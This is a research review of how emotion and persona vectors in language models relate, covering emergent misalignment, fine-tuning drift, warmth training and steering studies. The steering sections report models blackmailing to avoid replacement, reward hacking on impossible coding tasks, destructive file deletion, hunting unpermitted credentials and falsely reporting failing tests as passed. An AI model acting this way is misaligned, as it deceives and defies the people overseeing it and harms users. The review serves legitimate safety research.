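Persona vectors were less useful for predicting, before training, how much misalignment a dataset would cause. The researchers taught the model the same false facts in two ways. One dataset instructed the model to assert each fact, and the other described a world in which it was true. For 11 of 12 facts, training on the instructions caused more misalignment. Yet when the researchers ran both datasets through the original model, the persona projections were about the same. The projections seem to have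 reflected that the data were false, but not how training on the data would change the model's character. The link that Chen and colleagues reported concerns changes measured after training, so this result doesn't contradict it.

Researchers call broad misbehavior after narrow training *emergent misalignment*. In the original example, a model trained to write insecure code went on to advocate enslaving humans. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the internal changes behind it in four open models. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into many features, each active on only some kinds of text. They fine-tuned some copies of the models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and others on good advice from the same field, then subtracted one set of changes from the other to remove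 the effects of training on that field in general.

Training on harmful advice made features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play more active. It made features for refusal, crisis response, empathetic language and the model's identity as an assistant less active. So the training also made the emotional tone more mocking and less empathetic. But Vetter and colleagues didn't compute emotion vectors, and a feature for empathetic language could represent a way of writing more than an emotion.

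Most of the features that changed had no obvious connection to alignment, and the size of a feature's change did not predict how much misalignment it caused when the researchers steered with it. So a large shift along an emotion direction after fine-tuning would not show that the emotion caused the new behavior. However, steering with a single "harmful jailbreak persona" feature made Gemma 3 27B give misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% from fine-tuning.

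*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) questions whether emergent misalignment is a change of persona. The researchers measured how far each test question was from the center of the training data in the base model's activation space. After training, questions closer to that center drew more evil answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil. Distance should matter little if fine-tuning only added a constant evil vector, so the result fits a change in how the model responds to certain situations better than a shift in its usual level of evil. Li and colleagues also found no general misalignment direction that transfers from one fine-tuned model to another.

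*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), by contrast, reports overlap between separately fine-tuned models. Earlier work had found similar misalignment directions in such models, and this paper traces which attention heads contribute to the direction in each. Three of the five most important head locations were the same in every fine-tuned model. Heads in the same location can still produce different outputs, so a direction found in one model may still fail to transfer to another.

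In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternately trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment caused by the risky advice, and more risky advice didn't bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, risky advice made the model misaligned again. Abrupt changes in the fine-tuned weights, which earlier researchers had linked to the onset of misalignment, did not consistently match changes in behavior. Warm and flat training data can also easily differ in length, so comparing them raises the same problem.

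### The drift that any fine-tuning causes

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, studied 24 traits in three models. They fine-tuned a model toward one trait at a time and measured how much the other 23 changed. The other traits moved about a quarter as much as the target. Much of that movement had little to do with which trait was the target. Predicting each run's side effects from the average of the other runs gave a correlation of 0.58 with the actual side effects.

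In Qwen3.5-9B, this shared drift made the model more likely to claim sentience, more willing to comply with harmful requests and less caring toward users. The drift had a correlation of 0.88 with the difference between the model and its base version, so fine-tuning on almost any trait seems to have undone part of the post-training. Training on data designed to show no particular trait produced a weaker version of the same drift.

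The drift could create a false link between traits and emotions. Post-training made Claude more brooding and less playful. If later fine-tuning partly undid such a change in an assistant, the assistant would become more playful whether the data were sycophantic, cautious or power-seeking. A researcher who trained only on sycophancy might conclude that sycophancy and playfulness are connected.

In an earlier experiment in the same study, Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned 24 copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, one for each trait in an earlier version of their list, and measured the average change in each copy's activity on 50 neutral prompts. All 276 pairs of changes had a positive cosine similarity, between 0.09 and 0.84, even when the two traits were opposites in behavior. The component of each change along a shared drift was 52% of the change's length, so the drift alone contributes about 0.27 (0.52²)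 to the similarity of any two changes.

Even after the researchers removed the drift, traits that behaved as opposites were no more opposed in the model's activity than random pairs of traits. In the behavioral results, the traits fell into six groups that tended to change together, but only one, empathy, reappeared as an axis in the activity more clearly than chance. The drift may partly reflect the copies learning to write like an assistant. It can't have been a return to the base model, because that is where these copies started.

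Empathy is also the group most clearly connected to emotion. This might mean fine-tuning changes emotional tone along a more consistent direction than it changes other aspects of character. But the experiment covered one model with one training run per trait, and it included no emotion vectors. In the study's later experiments, supervised fine-tuning for neuroticism, the most emotional trait on the list, did not raise neuroticism by the required amount in any of the three models. The study therefore provides little evidence about what happens when a trait consists largely of emotion.

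### Training a model to be warm

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in Nature, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote the model replies in a set of real conversations to give them a warmer emotional tone, while aiming to keep the content the same. They fine-tuned five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations and then tested them on factual and medical questions.

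Warmth training made the models wrong more often than the originals, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap grew to 11 points when users stated a false belief, and the warm models were about 40% more likely to affirm such beliefs. The gap was 11.9 points when users expressed sadness with their question, so the training also changed how the models responded to sad users.

The researchers checked whether fine-tuning of any kind would have raised error rates. They trained three of the models on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten in a cold style that was direct and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning in general probably doesn't explain the warm models' extra errors. The warm models also wrote shorter replies, but that doesn't explain the increase, which still averaged 7 points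 after the researchers adjusted for length.

The experiment can't settle whether warmth and sycophancy share a direction, because Ibrahim and colleagues measured behavior, not internal activity. The training data may have taught some of the sycophancy directly. An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes the rewriting instructions. They require the rewrites to preserve all facts, but also to validate the user's feelings and sound like a trusted friend. Validating someone's feelings is close to agreeing with them, so a model might learn to agree from examples of validation. The models may also have learned in pretraining that warm people tend to avoid contradicting others, which is the hypothesis Ibrahim and colleagues started from.

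Hunter and colleagues' results suggest that caring about users and sycophancy don't always go together. In their experiments, sycophancy changed along with narcissism and power-seeking, while caring about the user changed along with agreeableness. A model can protect users' interests without flattering them. The rewrites in the warmth study may have taught mainly a warm style.

Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, tried to separate warmth from accommodation in the training data. They start from the finding that warmth training makes models easier to trick into producing harmful content. Ibrahim and colleagues found no such effect, but they tested plain harmful requests. To test whether the cause was empathy itself or the way researchers had built the data, Cheung and Yang rewrote the users' messages to be disagreeable and paired them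 with warm, calming replies. A test of sycophancy would also need warm replies that tell users they are wrong.

### Training a model to be less distressed

Post-training can make a model more emotional as well as less. In *Gemma Needs Help* (2026), Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders gave models unsolvable number puzzles and other questions, then repeatedly told them their answers were wrong. Gemma 3 27B reached a high level of frustration in over 70% of eight-turn conversations. It apologized abjectly, said it was giving up, and sometimes degenerated into strings of sad faces. Apart from Google's Gemma and Gemini models, every model they tested reached that level of frustration less than 1% of the time.

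The base models were much more alike. To compare base and instruction-tuned models, the researchers had both continue paraphrased openings of Gemma's frustrated replies. When the openings were still neutral, Gemma's base model became highly frustrated in 2% of continuations and its instruction-tuned version in 6%. The instruction-tuned versions of Qwen and OLMo never did. Post-training increased the tendency in Gemma and reduced it in the other two families. Even if all these models have similar emotion directions from pretraining, their developers' post-training choices affect how readily each one shows distress.

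Soligo and colleagues largely eliminated Gemma's frustrated replies by training it with DPO on 280 frustrated replies to number puzzles, each paired with a calm reply to the same puzzle. High-frustration replies fell from 35% to 0.3% across the evaluations, including on questions that weren't puzzles, and scores for mathematics and reasoning did not fall. Telling the model to stay calm was less effective and left 10.5% of its puzzle replies highly frustrated.

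Before DPO, Gemma's average frustration rose from 1.5 to 5.5 out of 10 between the first and eighth turns, so most of its frustration was a response to repeated rejection. DPO might have reduced that response or made the model calmer all the time. Comparing emotion projections at the first and eighth turns, before and after training, would distinguish these two possibilities.

The researchers report that negative emotion fell inside the model as well as in its words. But in a post also titled *Gemma Needs Help*, they warn that training a more capable model against emotional output could hide the expression without changing whatever drives it. The study lacks the trait measurements needed to judge whether emotion and trait directions are separate. Gemma's distressed replies were full of groveling apologies, so training them away might also have reduced sycophancy. If it did, the cause could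 be that the calm replies contained fewer apologies, rather than that distress and sycophancy share a direction.

### A test with both sets of vectors

No study appears to have fine-tuned one model toward a trait and toward an emotional tone, then measured full sets of emotion and persona vectors after each. For sycophancy and warmth, the experimenter would need four training datasets that answer the same questions from mistaken users:

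| | Corrects the user | Agrees with the user |
|---|---|---|
| **Flat tone** | Control | Sycophancy only |
| **Warm tone** | Warmth only | Both |

The same language model should write all four datasets, with replies matched in length. Hunter and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on another model's ordinary answers tends to take on that model's character, so datasets written by different models would introduce differences of their own.

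After training, the experimenter would run the same text through every copy of the model. If each copy wrote its own replies, the warm copy's projection onto the "loving" vector would rise just because its text was warmer. The text should include both neutral and emotional messages, to distinguish a shift in the baseline from a change in how the model responds to emotional messages. The experimenter would also recompute all the vectors in each copy to see whether any had changed direction.

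The control measures the drift, since it has neither the trait nor the tone. Here is an invented set of shifts in which sycophancy and warmth respond separately:

| Training | Sycophancy, raw | "Loving", raw | Sycophancy, drift removed | "Loving", drift removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | +2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sycophancy only | +8 | −1 | +6 | 0 |
| Warmth only | +2 | +4 | 0 | +5 |
| Both | +8 | +4 | +6 | +5 |

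Without the control, drift alone would make it look as if sycophancy training made the model less loving and warmth training made it more sycophantic.

Suppose instead that warmth training raised the sycophancy projection by 1.5 after the drift was removed. If the "loving" and sycophancy vectors have a similarity of 0.3, a move of 5 units along "loving" would produce that increase through overlap alone. Overlap from the same move could not fully explain an increase of 4. The experimenter could also measure movement along the remainder directions, which do not overlap, and test whether the warmth-trained copy agrees with false claims more often.

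Subtracting the control is safer than subtracting the average of all the shifts, which Hunter and colleagues did with 24 traits. If there are only two shifts, subtracting their average always leaves them pointing in exactly opposite directions. The distortion is small for 24 unrelated shifts of equal length, where each pair ends up with a similarity of about −0.04. However, noise in the control makes the shifts look more alike, as it would in any shared baseline. Training several control copies and using a different one for each comparison avoids this.

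The design needs several training runs per dataset. It also needs at least one more pair of concepts, because warmth and sycophancy occur together so often in human writing that a result for them alone might not extend to other emotions and traits. One option is anger and malice, tested with malicious advice in a calm voice and harmless advice in an angry one.

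## Whether steering an emotion changes a trait, and the reverse

Fine-tuning changes a whole model, whereas steering pushes its activity along one chosen direction. Steering is therefore a more direct way to test whether emotions and traits depend on each other. They are causally independent if steering either one leaves the other unchanged. Researchers need to test this both ways, because steering an emotion could change a trait even if steering the trait doesn't change the emotion.

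Researchers have often steered emotions and measured trait-like behavior, and the behavior usually changes. They have hardly tried the reverse.

### Emotion steering in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model feedback on its earlier answers and scored whether it stood by them or gave in to the user. Steering toward "happy", "loving" or "calm" made it more sycophantic, while steering away from them made it less sycophantic but harsher, meaning needlessly critical or negative. Steering toward "desperate", "angry" or "afraid" also made it harsher and had mixed effects on sycophancy.

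Steering away from "calm" could make the model extremely harsh. In one reply, it swore at the user who believed their paintings predicted disasters, told them they were having a mental breakdown, and demanded in capital letters that they see a psychiatrist. It didn't endorse the delusion, so the reply would score as an improvement on a test that measured only sycophancy.

The researchers also steered the model in a version of the blackmail test about an executive's affair in which a new AI system will soon replace the model. They used an earlier snapshot of the model because the finished version recognized the scenario as a test too often to blackmail anyone. In a separate test, the model had to write a function that would pass an impossibly strict speed test. It could admit failure or cheat with code that worked only for the kind of input in the tests, which is called reward hacking. The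 table shows the effect of pushes one-twentieth as long as a typical activity vector.

| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the coding task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Toward "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Toward "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across seven impossible coding tasks, the cheating rate rose from about 5% with strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70% with strong steering toward it. The same change in steering for "calm" lowered the rate from about 65% to 10%.

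Other emotions fit this pattern less well. Steering toward "happy" and toward "sad" both reduced blackmail, so the effect doesn't depend only on whether an emotion is pleasant. Steering away from "nervous" increased blackmail, and the model then expressed few moral doubts. Steering slightly toward anger also increased blackmail, but steering harder reduced it, because the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage.

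When the researchers steered toward "desperate", the model cheated more without any visible emotion in its writing. Steering away from "calm" also made it cheat, but its writing then included bursts of capitals and text questioning whether it was supposed to cheat. An emotion vector can change a model's behavior without changing its tone, so a test of whether a trait affects emotion has to measure the emotion vectors directly as well as the tone of the replies.

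These experiments show that emotion vectors affect behavior associated with bad character, but the researchers did not measure what happens to persona vectors. Blackmail in one scenario is also weak evidence about a trait, since a trait should appear across many situations.

### Separating positive emotion from compliance

Steering toward "happy" or "loving" might increase sycophancy because these emotions are warm, or because a warm character often wants approval. A 2026 experiment on Qwen 2.5-32B-Instruct and Gemma 3 27B tried to separate these two explanations. The experimenters computed 21 vectors with the method used for emotion vectors, each from 600 stories. They averaged "happy", "loving" and "proud" into a positive-emotion vector, and "approval-seeking", "validation-seeking" and "people-pleasing" into a compliance vector. The compliance vectors aligned with positive valence at +0.74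 in Qwen and +0.72 in Gemma.

The experimenters then subtracted from each group vector its component along the other. They steered with both original vectors and both remainders at layer 40, using 100 prompts that included delusional claims, bad business ideas and pseudoscience. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each reply endorsed a false or doubtful claim, and whether its tone was warm, neutral or harsh.

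| Steering toward | Sycophantic replies in Qwen | Sycophantic replies in Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | About 20% | About 17% |
| Positive emotion | Increased | Increased |
| Compliance | Increased to about 80% | Increased to about 62% |
| Positive emotion with compliance removed | Increased | Increased |
| Compliance with positive emotion removed | Decreased to about 18% | Decreased |

Compliance increased sycophancy only through the part it shared with positive emotion, although the experimenters had expected approval-seeking to drive it. They found much the same pattern in two-turn conversations with Qwen in which the user repeated the claim and accused the model of being dismissive.

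In Qwen, removing positive emotion mostly canceled the effect of compliance, but there is little sign of a reversal. The rate fell only from about 20% to 18%, and a rate of 20% has a standard error of 4 percentage points if each of the 100 prompts counts once.

The steering results are also less independent than they look. Let *p* be the positive-emotion direction and *r* the compliance remainder, both of length 1. If 0.74 is the similarity between the two group vectors, then

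compliance = 0.74*p* + 0.67*r*

positive emotion with compliance removed = 0.67*p* − 0.74*r*

Steering along the positive-emotion remainder therefore also steers away from the compliance remainder. If *p* increases sycophancy, *r* slightly decreases it, and the effects roughly add up, then both mixtures must increase it. The four steering results reduce to two findings, that positive emotion increases sycophancy and that the part of compliance at right angles to positive emotion doesn't.

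It is less clear what those directions represent. The compliance vector came from stories about characters who want approval, whereas a persona vector for sycophancy comes from a model's own flattering answers. The experiment therefore compared two emotion-style vectors, and its compliance vector may differ from the one a persona study would find. A better test would compute the sycophancy vector with the persona method in the same model, then subtract the positive emotion vector from it.

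The remainder may also be a direction that the model rarely uses. It is hard to picture people-pleasing with everything pleasant removed, and steering along this direction might produce behavior that never occurs otherwise. Measuring how much the model's activity varies along this direction in ordinary replies would help test this. A language model judge that scores warmth and agreement together could also mistake a kind tone for agreement. Human ratings of a sample of replies would show how often this happened.

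Replies stayed warm as the experimenters steered toward the compliance remainder. If this holds up with better measurements, developers could reduce flattery without making a model cold. The harshness that appeared in Claude did not appear in every model. Steering away from positive emotion made Qwen somewhat harsher but never made Gemma harsher.

Sycophancy may be more than one trait. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares vectors for agreeing with a user's false factual claims and with a user's opinions. In Gemma-3-12B, the two vectors had a similarity of 0.84, and each could steer both behaviors about equally well. In Llama-3.1-8B, opinion sycophancy varied by 59% when steered with its own vector but by only 19% with the factual one. Steering an emotion could therefore affect one kind of sycophancy without affecting the other.

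### Steering along valence and arousal

Testing emotions one at a time makes it hard to tell whether "calm" affects behavior because it is pleasant or because it is subdued. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) separated these two properties, valence and arousal. They computed vectors for 27 emotions from 211,225 labeled texts, then looked for combinations of the vectors' main components that matched the model's own ratings of each emotion on both properties. This gave them two axes at right angles, and they steered Llama 3.1-8B along each one at every layer and token.

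Lowering arousal made the model refuse more requests, and raising it made the model comply more. On one set of harmful requests, the refusal rate was 86.5% without steering, 93.5% at a strength of −0.30 and 59.5% at +0.30. It fell to about 5% at +0.45, but 29% to 71% of replies under arousal steering at that strength were too abnormal to count as ordinary output, so the results at milder strengths are more informative. Steering along nine random directions changed refusal by no more than 3 percentage points, so the effect wasn't a general reaction to steering.

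Sycophancy rose and fell with arousal. On political questions, the model chose the user's stated view 78% of the time without steering, 61% with lower arousal and 84% with higher arousal. Valence had a less regular effect. Negative valence reduced the rate on political questions to 47%, but on a survey about language research, steering toward either positive or negative valence lowered it from 97%.

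These results don't clearly match those from Claude, where "calm" increased sycophancy. Calm is pleasant as well as low in arousal, so the effect of its pleasantness might outweigh the effect of its low arousal. The tests also differed, since Claude had to decide whether to defend its answers, while Llama chose between fixed options after reading the user's opinion. The effect of an emotion on sycophancy seems to depend on the model and the test.

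Sun and colleagues propose that steering affects refusal partly through individual words. Refusals often begin with "I can't", and compliant answers with "Here". In the vectors the model uses to score possible next words, refusal words lie toward the unpleasant and subdued ends of the two axes. Steering in that direction would therefore make refusal words more likely, and once the model had written one, the rest of the refusal would follow, even if no internal trait of caution changed.

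To test this, the researchers fixed the model's scores for 21 telltale words at their values from the start of the reply.

| | No steering | Lower arousal (strength −0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| Scores free to change | 86.5% refusals | 90.0% refusals |
| Scores for telltale words fixed | 26.0% refusals | 44.0% refusals |

Fixing the scores of 21 random words changed nothing. This is strong evidence that refusal depends on the telltale words. The evidence that steering works through them is weaker, because fixing their scores widened the gap between steered and unsteered refusal from 3.5 to 18 percentage points. Refusal had little room to rise above 86.5%, so the 3.5-point gap may understate the effect of steering. The fixed scores may also have already included some of that effect, if steering had changed them at the start of the reply. The researchers tested only refusal, so the cause of the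 change in sycophancy remains unknown.

### Directions within empathy

Empathy is a useful test case because it has both emotional and non-emotional parts. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* examines three parts: acknowledging what someone feels, showing understanding of their situation, and asking them to say more. The researchers computed a direction for each part in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, then used a 0-to-2 scale to score steered replies to people seeking support.

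Steering Llama toward asking questions raised its score for asking questions by 0.57 and lowered its score for acknowledging feelings by 0.225. The two directions had a similarity of +0.08, so the second score should have risen slightly. The researchers suggest that questions took the place of sympathetic sentences. Steering a trait could likewise reduce emotional expression, even if the model represents the two separately, because a reply has limited room.

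The researchers subtracted from each direction everything that the other two could reproduce. In Llama, the direction for understanding then kept 50% of its effect, and the direction for asking questions kept 84%. Overlapping directions can therefore still give partly separate control. Empathy in a model has several parts, and a developer who steers the emotional part may leave the others unchanged or even weaken them.

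### Emotion and persona vectors in one model

The closest thing to a direct comparison is an experiment in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026). The researchers cut off real coding transcripts just before a destructive action, such as deleting files that the user hadn't asked to delete. They then had an earlier version of the model continue the transcripts while steering it.

| Vectors steered toward | Deliberation before acting | Destructive actions |
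|---|---|---|
| Pleasant emotions (peaceful, relaxed) | Less | More |
| Unpleasant emotions (frustration, paranoia) | More | Fewer |
| Careful personas (perfectionist, cautious, analytical) | More | Fewer |

Activity in unsteered transcripts matched these effects. Pleasant emotions were more active just before destructive actions than before harmless pauses to think, while unpleasant emotions and careful personas were less active.

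Emotion and persona vectors can therefore affect the same behavior in one model, apparently by changing how much it deliberates. But the experiment doesn't show that they affect each other. Paranoia might make the model more cautious, or paranoia and caution might separately lead it to think longer. Anthropic does not report whether steering a persona changed the emotion readings, or whether steering an emotion changed the persona readings.

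Post-training increased the activity of the careful personas, while emotion activity stayed mostly similar to the base model's. This is some evidence that emotion and persona trait directions are distinct.

The results also show that no single trait of good behavior rises and falls with calm, so an emotion vector is a poor guide to character in general. Steering toward "calm" made Sonnet 4.5 less likely to blackmail and cheat, but steering toward "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the Mythos version more likely to destroy things. Calm may reduce harm caused by panic but increase harm caused by carelessness.

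The same change in behavior can have different causes. In another Mythos transcript, the model was searching for login credentials it had no permission to use. Steering either toward or away from a feature for "unsafe and risky code" suppressed the search. When steered toward the feature, the model often recognized the danger and refused, whereas when steered away, it never considered the search. Measuring only the final behavior would have missed this difference.

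### What a shared effect could mean

If steering an emotion changes a trait's behavior, the emotion may help produce that behavior. For example, desperation could make a model willing to cheat. The emotion and the behavior may instead both depend on how the model represents its situation, and steering the emotion vector may change this representation too. Or the steering may disturb much of what the model does.

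Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that steering emotions and steering traits can both change behavior by changing how the model represents its situation. People describe hopeless situations in the language of despair, so a vector built from stories about desperate people may represent having few options left. Steering with that vector would then work because it partly overlaps with the model's representation of the situation. Peiris points out that Mythos became more careful when steered toward either paranoia, an emotion, or perfectionism, a trait. Both might lead the model to represent its situation as one that calls for caution.

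Some of the other arguments are weaker. Peiris notes that steering toward "desperate" produced cheating without desperate language, but desperate people can also stay composed. In another case, Mythos failed to prove a theorem, and its "hopeful" and "satisfied" readings rose as it presented a wrong proof. The rise could reflect a change of situation, from being stuck to having an answer, but it could also reflect emotion, because people feel satisfied when they wrongly think they have succeeded.

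In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating the two accounts. They told models to write stories in which one of 50 tasks, such as tuning an old piano, went well or badly, without using emotional words or saying directly how the task was going. The difference in activity between the two kinds of story gave a direction for "task badness". They split this direction into a mood part, which a combination of 53 emotion vectors could reproduce, and a task part at right angles to all of them. The mood part made up 34% of the direction's squared length, compared with about 1% expected by chance.

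They then subtracted various directions while Qwen3.6-27B worked on an impossible coding task. Every push was a quarter as long as the activity vector.

| Direction subtracted | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| None, or a random direction | 97% |
| Nostalgia | 83% |
| Task impossibility | 80% |
| Task part of task badness | 70% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Task badness | 39% |
| Mood part of task badness | 33% |

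The mood part had more effect than the task part, which favors emotion as a route to cheating. If only the situation mattered, the task part should have had more effect. But the emotion vectors also came from stories, and stories about desperate people are usually about desperate situations, so the mood part may contain information about the situation too. The task part still reduced cheating by 27 percentage points, so emotion vectors don't capture everything that affects cheating.

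Subtracting the nostalgia direction reduced cheating by 14 points, even though nostalgia has no obvious connection with coding. Part of desperation's 33-point effect may therefore come from disturbing the model's emotional tone in any way. A random direction is too weak a control to reveal this.

Stronger steering stopped the cheating altogether, but it did so by stopping the model from detecting its own failures. In 13 of 20 runs, the model reported that a failing test had passed. With milder steering, it still identified the tests as impossible and usually kept submitting honest fixes.

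Even the milder push moved task badness about ten times as far as it rose in ordinary runs, where it went from 3.8% to 6.1% of the activity's length during the ten turns before the model cheated. Steering therefore shows that the direction can affect cheating, but not how much ordinary cheating it causes. The effect also varied between models. In GPT-OSS-20B, subtracting task badness reduced cheating, but adding it didn't increase cheating. In Gemma-4-31B, steering worked in both directions on one task and had no effect on another, whose instructions didn't make clear whether copying a competitor's work counted as cheating.

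### Steering a trait and reading emotions

No study appears to have steered a model along a persona vector and measured a full set of emotion vectors. The nearest evidence is behavioral. Ogasawara and colleagues found that steering Llama 2 against sycophancy made it much less warm. They then tried to keep the warmth by steering against sycophancy and toward warmth at the same time.

| Method | Sycophancy score | Warmth score |
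|---|---|---|
| No steering | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Against sycophancy only | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| Both, adding the two vectors | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, setting each trait separately | 51.5 | 43.0 |

Setting the traits separately recovered less than half of the lost warmth. This could mean that warmth depends on sycophancy inside the model. But the researchers may never have had a direction for either trait alone, because hardly any of the examples they used to find the directions were warm without also being sycophantic.

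The empathy study gives some evidence about internal activity, although it used persona prompts rather than persona vectors. Telling Llama that it was "a cynical person" reduced its score for acknowledging feelings by 0.55. In all three models, only about 3% of the change in activity caused by persona prompts (measured by squared length) lay along the three empathy directions. Chance would give less than 0.1%, so personas do affect activity along these directions. But the small share suggests that a persona can alter emotional expression without moving the model far along the directions that researchers use to control it. A full set of emotion vectors might have captured more of the change.

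A proper test would use both emotion and trait vectors in the same model. To compare "loving" with sycophancy, the experimenter would first find the strength at which each vector changes its own target by the same amount, such as 20 points on a judge's scale. Adding vectors of equal length would be a poor way to match them, because some concepts are easier to steer than others.

The experimenter would then steer the model toward sycophancy and measure "loving" in two settings. In the model's own replies, "loving" could rise because the words are warmer. A fixed text stays the same with and without steering, so any change there must come from the steering. If the sycophancy and "loving" vectors overlap, steering will shift "loving" by a predictable amount. An increase beyond that amount in later layers would suggest that the model links sycophancy with "loving". Repeating the test with the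 overlap removed would check this.

An experimenter could also test whether steering toward sycophancy produces flattery through warmth. This would mean steering toward sycophancy while holding the projection onto the "loving" direction at its unsteered level in every later layer.

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| "Loving" rises, and holding it down prevents the extra flattery | Sycophancy produces flattery through warmth |
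| "Loving" rises, but holding it down leaves the extra flattery | Warmth is a side effect of sycophancy |
| "Loving" stays the same, although steering "loving" increases flattery | Warmth affects sycophantic behavior, but sycophancy doesn't affect warmth |
| Steering either one leaves the other's readings and behavior unchanged | The two are causally independent, at least for this pair |

The experimenter should repeat all this in reverse, steering "loving" while holding sycophancy down. An unrelated emotion, such as nostalgia, would be a better control than a random direction alone. The experimenter should also test each vector at several strengths, because Kelkar and colleagues found that steering harder with their role vectors did not always increase the effect on sycophancy.

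A finding of no effect would need careful checking. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 behaviors in Llama 2 7B Chat and found that some are much harder to steer than others. Steering can also work on average but fail or backfire on individual prompts. If steering toward sycophancy seems to leave "loving" unchanged, the experimenter should first confirm that the steering increases flattery on those prompts, then check whether "loving" rose on some prompts and fell on others, so that the changes canceled out.

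## Whether a trait is a pattern of emotional states

Comparing emotion directions with trait directions assumes that emotions and traits are different things. Some personality psychologists doubt this even for people. If being a warm person just means being in a warm state more often than others, a model needs no separate direction for the trait. The average activation along one direction could represent the trait, and fluctuations around that average could represent the state.

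### Traits as distributions of states

Fleeson and Jayawickreme (2014), in *Whole Trait Theory*, describe a trait partly as a distribution of states. If you recorded how anxious someone was every hour for a month, the readings would cluster around the person's usual level and spread out on either side. An anxious person's readings would have a higher center than a calm person's, but the two sets would overlap, so the anxious person would sometimes be the calmer of the two. *The Dirichlet Dual Response Model* cites studies that sampled people's experiences in daily life and found that the width of this spread is also a stable characteristic of a person.

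The lasting rise in Claude's "brooding" readings after post-training looks like a shift in the center of such a distribution.

However, the theory doesn't imply that traits consist of emotions. According to *Character strength traits, states, and emotional well‐being*, a personality state has the same emotional, behavioral and cognitive content as the matching trait but doesn't last as long. A moment of sycophancy could therefore consist of agreeing with a false claim, with hardly any emotion involved.

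In Whole Trait Theory, a trait includes both a distribution of states and the goals, beliefs and interpretations that explain why a person reacts as they do. A high average on "loving" would describe a warm model without explaining what keeps the average high, and two models could have the same distribution for different reasons. The theory may therefore remove the need for separate emotion and trait directions, but emotions and traits could still depend on separate mechanisms.

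### Splitting the variance

Latent state-trait theory's split into trait, state and error gives a way to measure how much of a signal is stable. Applied to a projection, it becomes

reading = τ + σ + ε

Here τ is a persona's average over all situations. The state part, σ, is how far its average in the present situation departs from τ. *A Study of Latent State-Trait Theory Framework in Piecewise Growth Models* explains that this situation average is hypothetical, the value one would get by measuring the same person in the same situation again and again. The error, ε, is whatever remains in a single reading. The theory treats the three parts as uncorrelated, as *Analyzing latent state-trait and multiple-indicator latent growth curve models* sets out, so their variances add up. Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, use this to define the stable share:

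stable share = Var(τ) / (Var(τ) + Var(σ) + Var(ε))

Suppose a model plays many personas, and an experimenter records its projection onto the "loving" direction in many conversations with each. If the personas' average projections have a variance of 0.04, and the projections within each persona have a variance of 0.12, then stable differences between personas account for 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.12), or 25%, of the total variance.

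It would be a mistake to conclude that the other 75% is passing emotion. Some of it is noise, and some of it may reflect the persona's character. Here is one way the 0.12 could break down:

| Source of variation | Example for "loving" | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The persona's usual level | A nurse is warmer than a judge on average | 0.04 | 25% |
| The situation's effect on every persona | Both are warmer to a grieving user | 0.05 | 31% |
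| The persona's own reaction to the situation | The nurse warms to fear, the judge to remorse | 0.04 | 25% |
| Noise | The same persona in the same situation gives different readings | 0.03 | 19% |

Psychologists call the 25% for the usual level *consistency* and the 56% for the two kinds of reaction *occasion specificity*, as defined in *Level‐specific reliability coefficients from the perspective of latent state‐trait theory*. A judge's reliable softening at remorse is a settled disposition, but it counts toward occasion specificity because it is variation within the persona. Adding such reactions to the usual level raises the persona's contribution from 25% to 50%.

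Too few readings can create a stable share out of nothing. An average of three independent readings still has a third of the variance of a single reading, and a third of 0.12 is 0.04. With three readings per persona, the averages would therefore have a variance of 0.04 even if every persona had the same usual level. The experimenter has to subtract this part:

Var(τ) = variance of the averages − (variance within personas) / *n*

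where *n* is the number of readings per persona. With *n* = 3 the stable share in the example could be zero, while with *n* = 100 it would still be about 24%.

Research on people shows that this error can be large. Harry and colleagues scored three posts each from 1,667 Reddit users and reported that 26% to 28% of the variation in the users' psychological profiles was between people. Harry and Feng later corrected for the small number of posts and put the figure at about 1% for the Big Five. With three noisy scores per person, the uncorrected figure would be 25% even if people had no stable differences, which is close to what the first study reported. But the corrected figure is weak evidence that people lack stable traits, because the two methods used to score the posts had an average correlation of only 0.06 on the same trait, and that much noise could hide large differences between people.

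### What data the split needs

An experimenter needs many personas, many situations and repeated readings of each combination. *Making Multimethod Latent State–Trait Models for Random and Fixed Situations Accessible* (Tinhof and Mayer, 2025) explains why the situations should be the same for everyone. If each person is in a different, unrecorded situation, the analysis can't separate the situation's general effect from that person's own reaction to it.

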